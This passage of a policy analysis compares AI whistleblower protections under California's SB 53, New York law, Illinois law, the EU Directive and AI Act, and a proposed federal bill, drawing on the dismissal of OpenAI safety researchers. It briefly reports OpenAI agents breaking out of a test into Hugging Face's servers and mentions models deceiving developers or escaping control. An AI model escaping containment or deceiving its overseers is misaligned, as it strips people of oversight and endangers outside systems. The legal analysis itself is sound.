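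The charge against Wang is the easiest to understand. OpenAI's first statement, which Nolan quotes, referred to policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, and most companies would object if an employee opened an executive's inbox without a current reason. In her answer, Wang explains why she still had access but doesn't say whether she used it, or what for. The accusations against Balesni and Korbak, as they describe them, are much vaguer. "Speaking too much" doesn't sound like a breach of a clear policy, particularly at a company that had invited METR in and assigned Korbak to deal with it. But the two researchers were summarizing difficult conversations, and OpenAI may have told them more.

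Using disappearing messages doesn't show whether the researchers leaked secrets either. People who leak use them, but so do many people in the technology industry who don't. If the messages are gone, no one can use their contents as evidence for or against the researchers.

The public still doesn't know what the three shared, if anything, or whether Greenblatt received any details of a model's design. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which may not be the same as a model's design. It is also unclear whether any of the three had anything to do with the September article, and whether OpenAI searched the phones of everyone who knew about the design or only those of people it already suspected.

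Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. People with those views would be the most likely to object to Astra's design. They would therefore be the first people investigated, whether an investigator was honestly looking for a leak or a manager wanted an excuse to get rid of them.

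### Inquiries since the dismissals

Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November, according to Constantin. Democrats were the minority party in the House, so the signatories couldn't compel OpenAI to answer.

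The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI around the time of the dismissals. The subpoena concerns cybersecurity incidents and risks, but an investigator who wants to know how OpenAI monitored its agents may well ask what its safety staff had told their managers.

A lawsuit by the three would face an obstacle before the court considered motive. Bullock explains that California law generally protects whistleblowers who report to the government, law enforcement or their own company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. If OpenAI dismissed Balesni purely for talking to outside safety organisations, the dismissal may have been unwise but lawful. He would have a stronger case if he could show that OpenAI punished him for a protected warning to his managers. Korbak's case is less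 clear because he says he spoke to METR on the company's behalf. That makes it hard to call what he said a leak, but METR is still not a recipient that the law recognises.

### Proving the motive

OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner and the three researchers of mishandling information. This will probably remain the usual charge, whether or not it is the real reason for a dismissal. Safety researchers routinely handle confidential information and often work with people at other organisations. Confidentiality rules are so broad that a careful search of almost anyone's messages might turn up a violation, so an employer can often find a genuine one when it wants to dismiss a critic. But a leaker who is caught is also likely to claim to be a whistleblower.

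Even when the company proves that the violation happened, the dispute still depends on whether it would have dismissed somebody else for the same thing. Suppose 40 employees shared documents with outside researchers without permission last year. If 38 got a warning and the only two dismissed had criticised the company, the company would find the difference hard to justify. If all 40 were dismissed, the critics would have little basis for claiming that they were singled out. Only the company has those records, so a dismissed researcher is in much the same position as a refused borrower who can't see how the bank treated other applicants. The contributing-factor standard eases the worker's burden by making the employer justify the dismissal, but only for workers whose reports the law protects.

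American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason. Written reasons, like those the Platform Work Directive requires when an app closes a courier's account, would help dismissed employees and burden companies little. A letter on the day of dismissal would commit the company to one explanation before it had heard the employee's answer, and if the explanation later changed, a court could take the change as a sign of pretext.

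The evidence could be checked fairly while staying confidential. Judges in trade secret cases can appoint a neutral expert. A similar expert could read the surviving messages, compare them with OpenAI's policies and its treatment of other staff, and report whether the researchers had disclosed anything sensitive, without revealing the sensitive information in the report.

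## Protecting reports of broken rules and catastrophic risk: state and European AI laws

OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 disagree about what its policies let staff tell outsiders. A law can remove some of that uncertainty by listing what a worker may report and to whom. California, Illinois and the EU have such laws for AI, while New York relies on a law that covers every industry.

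### The case for a defined list

If a company promises in writing to test a model before releasing it and then skips the test, an engineer there can compare the promise with what happened and be fairly sure that a law against breaking such promises covers her report. If the law protected reports of "danger" instead, she would have to guess whether a judge, perhaps two years later, would find her fear reasonable. A list of protected reports is also easier for her employer to follow, because managers can learn which reports they mustn't punish. The company can still dismiss somebody who sends its model designs to a rival.

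The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an official analysis of the state's bill SB 53, quotes a letter against the bill from the state chamber of commerce and two technology trade associations. The groups wanted a "brightline threshold" for what employees could report, arguing that people doing experimental research often disagree about what is risky.

A list of reportable violations can also grow without anyone amending the whistleblower law. If the law protects reports of any legal violation, it automatically covers violations of each new safety duty. Legislators debate each duty in public and weigh its burdens, which is arguably better than leaving courts to decide case by case what counts as dangerous.

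The argument is weakest when a danger appears before anyone has written a rule about it, as often happens in AI. The business groups replied that existing law was enough, and cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting warnings about public health and safety. That act mainly protects reports of fraud and securities violations, so it would do little to protect someone who warned about a biological weapon.

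### California's general rule

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, as published on FindLaw, forbids employers to punish an employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. She can report it to a government agency, the police, her manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. She is protected even if reporting problems is part of her job. The section also protects people who refuse to take part in a violation, people whom the employer suspects of planning a report, and whistleblowers' relatives. An employer that retaliates can owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 on top of other remedies.

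Because the section covers only violations of law, it doesn't help the researcher in the biological weapons case. It doesn't protect contractors either, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The section also exempts employers who act against employees for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. A company could argue that unpublished test results are trade secrets, and an employee would need a lawyer to know whether the company was right.

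### What SB 53 adds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, created new safety duties for AI developers, so employees have more violations to report under section 1102.5. The bill also lets a smaller group, the "covered employees", report a catastrophic risk even when nobody has broken a law.

| | Reporting a violation of law | Reporting a catastrophic risk |
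|---|---|---|
| Who | Any employee | Covered employees only |
| About what | Any state or federal law, including SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk |
| To whom | Any government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate |
| Contractors | No | No |
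| Going to the press | No | No |
| Trade secrets | An exception favours the employer | The new section contains no such exception |

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and thefts of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that cause injury or loss of property. They also include cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

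The researcher would almost certainly qualify, since testing for biological dangers is his job. A security engineer who guards the weights probably would too, but a product engineer who came across the same results in a shared folder probably wouldn't. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), says the definition could cover a large share of a company's staff or only a few specialists, and that courts may have to decide.

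A catastrophic risk must involve one of three kinds of event: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user. The law excludes dangers from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity by the federal government.

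Employees covered by the law can report a catastrophic risk before it has hurt anyone. San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, appears to have misread the law when it reported that employees are generally protected only after somebody has been hurt. Most critical safety incidents do involve actual harm, but the law uses them to define which employees it covers.

### The internal channel and the courts

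SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and any response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. OpenAI's executives reportedly set aside a warning about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. If staff had sent that warning through such a channel, directors would have heard of it within about three months.

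The channel has two weak points. First, the law does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify who sent a report. Second, an employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she can win a retaliation case only if she had reasonable cause for that belief. An employee who is sincere but badly mistaken could therefore use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

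Under the contributing-factor standard that applies in court, once the researcher shows that his report played some part in his dismissal, the company must justify the dismissal by clear and convincing evidence. He can ask for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether his treatment would deter other covered employees from reporting. The order stays in force if the company appeals. For somebody whose visa depends on the job, an order restoring the job within weeks could be more useful than damages years later.

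A large developer that breaks its own safety framework can owe the state up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty for punishing an employee who reports the violation is only $10,000, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. As worded, the $10,000 penalty applies only to violations of section 1102.5, so it may not cover retaliation for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

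The employee's own lawsuit is a bigger deterrent, but what she could recover is uncertain. SB 53 lets a court award her lawyer's fees but doesn't spell out back pay or damages, an omission Luskin (2025) objects to in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. The Institute for Law & AI assumes that a successful whistleblower would get damages. That is probably the better reading, because SB 53 preserves remedies under other California laws, but the employee may have to argue the point.

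### How a broken promise becomes a violation

The most useful part of SB 53 for whistleblowers is outside its whistleblower section. It turns a developer's published safety promises into legal duties, as in this example:

1. A large developer publishes its safety framework, as the law requires. The framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for biological dangers before release.
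2. The company falls behind a competitor and releases a model without the test.
3. SB 53 requires the company to comply with its own framework, so skipping the test violates state law.
4. Any employee who has reasonable cause to believe this happened can report it under section 1102.5. She doesn't have to work on safety or estimate how many people might die. An accountant who noticed that nobody had paid the testers would have as much protection as the head of the safety team.

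Before 2026, the company would have broken a promise but no law. Employees can also report false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company in the biological weapons case wrote in a published summary that its tests had found nothing serious, both the researcher and the product engineer who saw the results in a shared folder could report the summary as a violation. They couldn't do so if the company described the danger honestly and released the model anyway.

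The companies write these promises themselves, which limits what employees can report. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as how the developer sets its danger thresholds and uses outside testers, but it doesn't specify what the developer must do about any of them. A company can therefore make a vague promise that is very hard to break, such as to use outside testers "where appropriate". It can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

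The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that competition would create the same incentive without a law, because a company that cut back its safety and disclosure programmes could move faster. Both pressures are probably real. Companies must publish changes to their frameworks, so comparing successive versions would help show which pressure is stronger.

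### Objections to the thresholds

Critics object most to the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI calls the number of deaths unprecedented in this kind of law and says a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be serious enough to report. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, told San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need a crystal ball to know whether a danger qualified.

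Rosenberg's objection is partly right. The researcher only has to show that he has reasonable cause to believe in a "foreseeable and material risk", not prove that anyone will die. Suppose he thinks there is a 1 in 200 chance that the model will contribute to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The attack is clearly large enough, and the law sets no minimum probability. But he can't know whether a judge would call 1 in 200 "material", so for catastrophic risks the list still leaves him with the kind of guess it was supposed to prevent.

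The harm must also come from a single incident. If a model gave dangerous medical advice to 200 people in different cities and they all died, that would be 200 incidents, and bad advice isn't on the list anyway. A cyberattack that a human criminal directs with a model's help isn't on the list either, however much damage it does, unless the model also escapes somebody's control. These cases are closer than the listed ones to the harms AI has already been accused of causing.

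The authorities who receive a report may also be unable to act on it. California's attorney general can sue over a violation of SB 53 but has no clear power to act on a danger that breaks no law. The state's Office of Emergency Services collects companies' incident reports but has no clear power to make a company change anything. The Institute for Law & AI finds no federal authority with established responsibility for these risks. The attorney general can pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the company might still release the model.

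### Why the drafters compromised

Early drafts of the bill protected contractors, board members and every employee. A panel of experts appointed by the governor had recommended covering contractors and outside parties too. The protections shrank between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final votes. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, later said he couldn't recall the details of the changes, and his office wouldn't name the people involved.

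Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that the bill limited who was protected because companies worried that some people would misuse broader protection and expose trade secrets. Encode AI wanted to protect the public while taking that concern seriously. Caution also made political sense because the governor had vetoed Wiener's broader bill the year before.

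The worry about secrets is a good reason to restrict who may receive a report, but a much weaker reason to restrict who may make one. A contractor who tests a model already knows its secrets, and California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, so a contractor's report could be kept confidential in the same way. Excluding contractors mostly lets a company reduce the number of protected people by hiring contractors instead of employees.

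### Which companies the law covers, and whether anyone has used it

California doesn't publish a list of frontier developers. Its law covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most companies don't disclose that figure. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as covered from public information. It counted only OpenAI as a large developer, a category based on revenue. That count looks too low, because the revenue test includes affiliates and xAI merged with the social network X in 2025.

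The number has almost certainly grown, since developers have trained much more capable models during 2026. METR's comparison of American and European rules, updated in July, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as examples of companies covered by this group of laws, but doesn't specify which laws apply to each company. Covered developers will be easier to identify from 2027, when large developers must file statements with New York State and the state must publish their names.

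There are no public figures yet on how many people have used SB 53's protections. The attorney general must publish an annual report on covered employees' disclosures, with names removed, starting on 1 January 2027. It will include only reports that reached the attorney general's office, not concerns resolved through a company's internal channel.

### New York's older and broader law

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of SB 53, but the final text published by the New York State Senate has no whistleblower section. It does preserve workers' rights under other laws. An early bill, described in Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, would have set penalties for retaliation of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California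 Makeover* (2026), amendments in March 2026 removed protections that also covered contractors and corporate officers. However, San Francisco Public Press had reported in December 2025 that New York would rely on its existing law, so the protections may have been removed earlier.

The omission matters less because section 740 of New York's Labor Law already covers most of what SB 53 does, and a good deal more. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, the official text, protects a worker who reports anything she reasonably believes violates a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The section sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't limit protection to safety staff. It also covers former employees and individual contractors who have no employees of their own. It allows reports to members of Congress, while SB 53's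 phrase "federal authority" leaves unclear whether they qualify.

New York adopted this position on 26 January 2022, when the present version of its law took effect, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. The older version, in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, protected a worker only if her employer had actually broken a law and the violation endangered the public, or if she was reporting health care fraud. She lost her protection if she was wrong about the law.

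Unlike SB 53, Section 740 requires a worker to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that somebody would destroy the evidence or that the supervisor already knows and won't act. The researcher could probably use the last exception once his manager had approved the release. But he would have to judge whether an exception applied, and he could lose his protection if a court disagreed.

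Section 740 provides fuller remedies than those written into SB 53. A court can order the employer to reinstate the worker, pay her lost wages and legal costs, and pay punitive damages if it acted wilfully or maliciously. The burden of proof is less favourable to the worker than under SB 53, because section 740 doesn't require the employer to prove its reason for acting against her by clear and convincing evidence. A worker who sues without any basis may also have to pay the employer's legal fees.

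Once the RAISE Act applies, a large developer that breaks its published framework will also violate New York law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Section 740 will then protect workers who report a breach of the framework, as well as those who report a danger. But section 740 is employment law, so it will mainly help people who work in New York. It doesn't cover a developer's engineers in San Francisco just because customers use their model in Manhattan.

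### Illinois's additions

Illinois's SB 315 also applies from 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it protects covered employees who report catastrophic risks and bans contracts that would silence them. METR notes that the act also lets employees report to Illinois's emergency management agency, and that reports to the attorney general go mainly through an existing workplace hotline. According to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the act also provides for internal reporting processes.

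A change to the state's general Whistleblower Act may matter more. It forbids retaliation for a good-faith disclosure of any violation of SB 315 and, unlike the neighbouring provisions, doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. METR suggests that it might therefore protect an employee who goes to the press, though a court might decide that the legislature didn't intend this.

Employees will have fewer violations of SB 315 to report in the first year. The duty to have a framework starts only on 1 January 2028, so until then a company can't violate the law by breaking one. Yearly independent audits start on the same day, and skipping one will be a violation that employees can report.

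### European protection for reports of breaches

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, financial services and data protection. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. Before then, the Directive covered a report about AI only if it also concerned one of the fields already on its list. Member states implement the Directive through national laws, some of which give more protection than it requires.

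It covers contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer for a report. The person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, and can report a breach that is very likely to happen as well as one that has already happened. She has three channels:

- Inside the organisation. Employers with at least 50 workers must generally have a channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months of that.
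- To a public authority. She can go there directly, without telling her employer first. The authority normally has three months to respond, or six if it can justify the delay.
- To the public. The Directive protects her if she has already reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. She can go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that going to the authority would be risky or useless, for example because it is colluding with the company.

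The "Right to Warn" letter did not specify who decides that other channels have failed. The Directive addresses this with deadlines and a test a court can apply. It protects only disclosures that the person reasonably thinks are necessary to reveal the breach. The researcher could perhaps tell a newspaper that a model helps people make weapons, but he would have no good reason to publish the prompts that make it do so.

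The worker's burden of proof is lighter than in California. If she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove it had proper grounds. In California, she must first show that the report contributed to the punishment.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and still answer follow-up questions. Since August 2026 the Office has had the power to enforce the act's rules for these models, so it may be able to do more about a report than California's attorney general.

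### What a worker can report in Europe but not in California

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, while SB 53 mostly requires them to describe how they do so. Releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards can therefore itself break the law in Europe. The act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The code of practice that most large developers have signed also covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out.

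| The report | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety employee tells the authorities that a lawful release could help somebody kill thousands | Yes | Yes, usually after telling a supervisor | Only if the company may be breaching EU law, such as the duty to reduce risks |
| An individual contractor reports the same danger | No | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
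| An employee warns that a product could kill a few people, though it breaks no law | No | Yes, usually after telling a supervisor | No |
| An employee reports software that unlawfully infers colleagues' emotions under the AI Act | Only if it also breaks American law | Only if it also breaks American law or endangers the public | Yes |
| An employee goes to the press after the authorities fail to act | No | No | Yes, if the report concerns a breach of EU law |

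Europe's list also has gaps. The rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring don't start until December 2027. Until then, a bank employee who finds that her employer's lending software lacks the documentation they will require has no breach of those rules to report. She may still be able to report a breach of data protection law.

Location is a larger obstacle for people who build frontier models, many of whom work in California. Anyone can use the AI Office's tool, including an engineer in San Francisco. But section 1102.5 protects reports of violations of American law, and METR describes the Directive's protection as applying to employees whose contracts are governed by EU law. If her employer dismissed her for reporting only a breach of the AI Act, she might have no protection under American or EU law.

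## Protecting reports of lawful dangers: the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

California law does little to protect an engineer who warns that a new model is dangerous, unless her employer has broken a law or she works on safety and expects a catastrophe. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, would protect her if the danger is "substantial and specific", even if the company has done nothing illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with Chris Coons, a Democrat, and four other senators. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a matching bill in the House.

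### Why lawful dangers need protection

Legislators cannot prohibit dangers they have not anticipated. A developer may discover that its new model has a dangerous capability that no earlier model had, and release the model within days. If the law protects only reports of violations, the staff who find such a danger have the least protection while nobody outside the company knows about it.

Protecting their warnings also puts little burden on companies. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that the bill requires no tests, licences or delays, and only stops a company from punishing people for reporting. They compare AI with Napster, the music-sharing service that started in 1999. Courts took years to settle whether such services were legal, and by then new ones had appeared with slightly different technology. An employee who wanted to report Napster in its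 first year couldn't have known whether she was reporting a violation.

In their AI example, a company's tests show that a new model, with a little jailbreaking, can carry out cyberattacks that cripple infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds weak safeguards, publicly misdescribes the test results and releases the model. An employee could perhaps report the false statement under SB 53, but not the release, because the damage is far below that law's $1 billion threshold.

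The bill requires a reported danger to be specific. This is reasonable because some dangers are lawful only because society has accepted them. Cars kill people every day, for example, and an engineer who reports that driving is risky tells the regulator nothing new. But society's acceptance of some dangers is a poor reason to ignore others that no legislator has heard of.

### The gap in federal law

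The United States has no general federal law that protects whistleblowers in private companies. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers reports of substantial and specific dangers, but only when government employees make them. For other workers, Congress has passed more than 20 separate laws on subjects such as aviation, nuclear power, pipelines and securities fraud.

Federal law protects a railway worker who reports a hazardous signal, but probably not an engineer at an AI company who reports that a model could break into the same signal and switch it off. Sayidali and colleagues apply this point to OpenAI's agents, which broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers in 2026. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

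### What the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to employers of any size and doesn't single out frontier developers or safety staff.

The bill would protect workers who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a lapse that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's defences against foreign spies would count as a report of one. The second is either a violation of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

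The bill's provision on violations of federal law applies well beyond frontier models because it includes violations committed while using AI. If a bank's lending software gave refused applicants false reasons, the bill would protect an employee who reported this as a breach of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bill could therefore help people contesting automated decisions, although its supporters rarely mention this.

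She could take her report to the Attorney General, a regulator, the police or any member of Congress. She could also tell her supervisor, or a colleague who she reasonably believes can investigate or fix the problem. The bill does not list journalists or private research groups such as METR as recipients.

An employer that retaliated would have to give the worker her job back, pay twice her lost wages with interest, and compensate her for other losses, including legal costs. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a campaign page, notes that the bill provides no punitive damages but argues that double back pay serves a similar purpose and is much easier to win.

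No contract could take these rights away. A confidentiality agreement couldn't prevent a protected report, and an employer couldn't force a worker into arbitration before she sought relief. The ban on forced arbitration matters because arbitration is usually private, while other employees and the public can learn what happened from a trial.

### The procedure borrowed from Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. Section 806 protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies, and it borrows most of its procedure from an airline safety statute. The AI bill borrows from the same statute, so a dismissed engineer's case would go like this:

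1. She complains to the Labor Department, which notifies the company and everyone else she names.
2. The department investigates. If it finds reasonable cause to believe her, it can order the company to take her back, and the company must do so even while it challenges the order.
3. Either side can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.
4. If the department hasn't reached a final decision within 180 days, and she hasn't caused the delay in bad faith, she can start again in a federal court and have a jury decide.
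5. The contributing-factor standard applies: she has to show only that her report probably played some part, while the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The two standards of proof differ on purpose. Suppose the jury is sure that an employee's report played some part in her dismissal, but thinks it 60 per cent likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway. That would be enough for the company to win an ordinary civil case, but under the bill it would lose.

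In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a dismissed worker needs to show only that their report contributed to the decision, not that the employer meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage securities for UBS, a bank, and told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant it. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, in February 2012. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury hadn't been required to find that UBS meant to retaliate.

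This would help staff at AI developers a good deal. A manager who dismisses a researcher for reporting to a regulator may sincerely believe that the company can no longer trust her with secrets. After *Murray*, a manager who gives that explanation comes close to admitting that the report contributed to the dismissal. Murray won on this point, but in 2025 the appeals court threw out his verdict again, this time because the trial judge had defined "contributing factor" too loosely for the jury.

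The bill's long time limits for lawsuits could mislead workers, because they must first complain to the Labor Department, and the deadline for that is much shorter. A worker could sue up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after learning the relevant facts, but never after ten years. Gitau and colleagues, whose analysis proposes amendments on behalf of the AI Whistleblower Initiative and a think tank called CARMA, take the later of the first two dates as the deadline. That is probably right, since the ten-year limit would otherwise never matter. The airline statute allows 90 days for the Labor Department complaint, and the bill doesn't replace that figure. Sarbanes-Oxley allows 180 days.

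The National Whistleblower Center praises the bill for giving people time to find another job before they challenge their old employer. But an engineer who relied on that and waited a year might find that she could no longer start a lawsuit, even though the deadline for bringing one was still far off. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence to the bill.

### One warning under four laws

Suppose an engineer maintains the computers a developer uses to test its models. A week before a release, she concludes that the new model could break into outside systems without being told to. She expects perhaps $50 million in damage and fears that a few hospital patients could die. Her managers know about the problem and have added a monitoring tool that she thinks is useless. The company has described the risk honestly and broken no rule. She warns a government agency, and the company fires her.

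The table assumes in each column that the law applies to her workplace.

| | Federal bill | California's SB 53 | New York's section 740 | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it protect her? | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company's response is inadequate | No, because she isn't safety staff and the expected harm is too small | Yes, because lives are at risk | No, unless she reasonably believes the company is breaching EU law |
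| Must she warn the company first? | No | No | Usually | No |
| Would it cover a contractor? | Yes | No | Yes, if the contractor has no employees | Yes |
| Could she go to the press? | No | No | No | Only about a breach, and usually only after the authorities fail to act |
| What must a protected worker show about the dismissal? | The report contributed to it | The report contributed to it | The employer was retaliating | She made a report and then suffered harm |
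| What can a protected worker win? | Her job, double back pay and damages | Legal fees, and probably damages | Her job, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages | Remedies that national law provides |

The answer under European law depends heavily on assuming that the company has broken no rule. But an engineer who thinks the monitoring tool is useless may have reasonable grounds to report a breach of the AI Act's duty to reduce serious risks.

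New York already gives this engineer most of what the federal bill would. The bill improves on New York law mainly by applying in California, where many AI developers are based, and by covering national security. If the model threatened a military network but nobody's health or safety, New York law might not protect her.

### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The bill's supporters worry most about the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". The AI bill covers reports of a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, while the Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues have found no other federal whistleblower law with the bill's wording, and they want Congress to delete the phrase. They argue that a worker would have to establish both the danger and the company's inadequate response, and that a company could cite any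 response, however superficial, as a defence.

They somewhat overstate the burden. The bill protects a worker who reasonably believes that the conduct she reports is a violation, so she wouldn't have to prove that the response was inadequate. The engineer in the table could win by explaining why she thought the monitoring tool was useless, even if she was wrong.

The wording would give less protection to someone who reports early. Suppose a worker finds the danger on Monday morning and tells her manager at once, and he dismisses her that afternoon. The company hasn't yet failed to respond to the danger, so she arguably hasn't reported a violation. A worker who waited a month while the company did nothing would be better protected. This is a strange result for a law meant to produce early warnings, and it would discourage the internal reports that companies say they prefer.

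The words do exclude complaints about dangers the company is already handling well, and they give the company a chance to act before an employee involves the government. But a company that handles a danger well has little reason to punish the person who spotted it. Deleting the words would lose very little, and courts could rely on more than three decades of decisions about the older standard.

### Outside evaluators

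METR and similar organisations test frontier models before release, often without payment from the developer. Gitau and colleagues warn that the bill would not protect these organisations' staff from retaliation by the developer, because they are neither its employees nor its contractors. For example, the developer could punish an evaluator for revealing that it had misreported her results to a regulator.

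*Lawson v. FMR* (2014) shows why this kind of drafting matters. Fidelity's mutual funds were public companies with no employees of their own, and private firms ran them. Two people at those firms said their employers had retaliated against them after they raised concerns about the funds. The firms replied that Sarbanes-Oxley protected only employees of public companies. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that it also protected employees of those companies' contractors. Under the firms' reading, almost nobody in the mutual fund industry could have used the law.

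The AI bill would probably give an evaluator similar protection against her own employer. It would forbid an employer to punish its staff for reporting an AI violation, and it doesn't require the violation to be the employer's own. If a developer pressed an evaluation organisation to dismiss her for such a report, the organisation would break the law by agreeing.

But a developer can retaliate more easily by ending her access, or her whole organisation's access, to its models, and nothing in the bill clearly prevents that. The bill also wouldn't protect her for raising the problem with the developer, because it covers internal reports only when they are made to people at her own employer. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This would close the gap, but it might also lead developers to let fewer outsiders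 in, because outside testing of this kind is largely voluntary and a developer might fear a lawsuit whenever it ended an arrangement.

### Visas, shares and stronger penalties

Many engineers at American AI companies are foreign nationals on work visas. A worker on an H-1B, the most common visa for these jobs, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, but the bill would make her wait 180 days before taking her case to court. Withdrawing her sponsorship would probably count as retaliation, since the bill forbids discrimination "in any other manner". However, a judgment two years later would be of limited help if she had already moved her family abroad.

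Gitau and colleagues would let her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending. She would first need documents making a credible case that she lost her status because of her report. That condition should deter people from filing complaints just to extend a visa, but it would also require immigration officials to judge the dispute before the Labor Department did.

The bill doesn't mention shares, which make up about half of many engineers' pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year. If half of that is in shares and back pay covers only cash, an engineer out of work for a year would get about $557,000 after doubling, which is what she would have earned anyway. If back pay includes shares, she would get more than $1.1 million. She could also claim the lost shares as ordinary damages,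 but courts have often called such losses speculative. Adding the word "equity" to the clause on back pay would remove most of this uncertainty.

Even $1.1 million is a small sum for a company that spends billions on its staff, so Gitau and colleagues also want fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for each violation. A company with revenue of $50 billion could owe $500 million for a single violation. They would have the law presume retaliation if a company punished someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company could show otherwise. California law already makes this presumption for some workplace complaints.

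Their proposal for criminal penalties goes too far. A manager who deliberately retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger. Since reports of danger are the main reason for the bill, the higher maximum would usually apply. Managers might become afraid to discipline anyone who had ever raised a concern.

### Going public and the fear of leaks

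The engineer would lose her protection under the bill if she went to a newspaper, even if every authority had ignored her. Gitau and colleagues would protect a public disclosure if other channels had failed or would be futile, if reporting through them would lead to retaliation or the hiding of evidence, or if the danger was imminent and serious. They would not protect public disclosures of classified information. Their conditions resemble the EU Directive's, except that a worker wouldn't need to suspect a breach of law.

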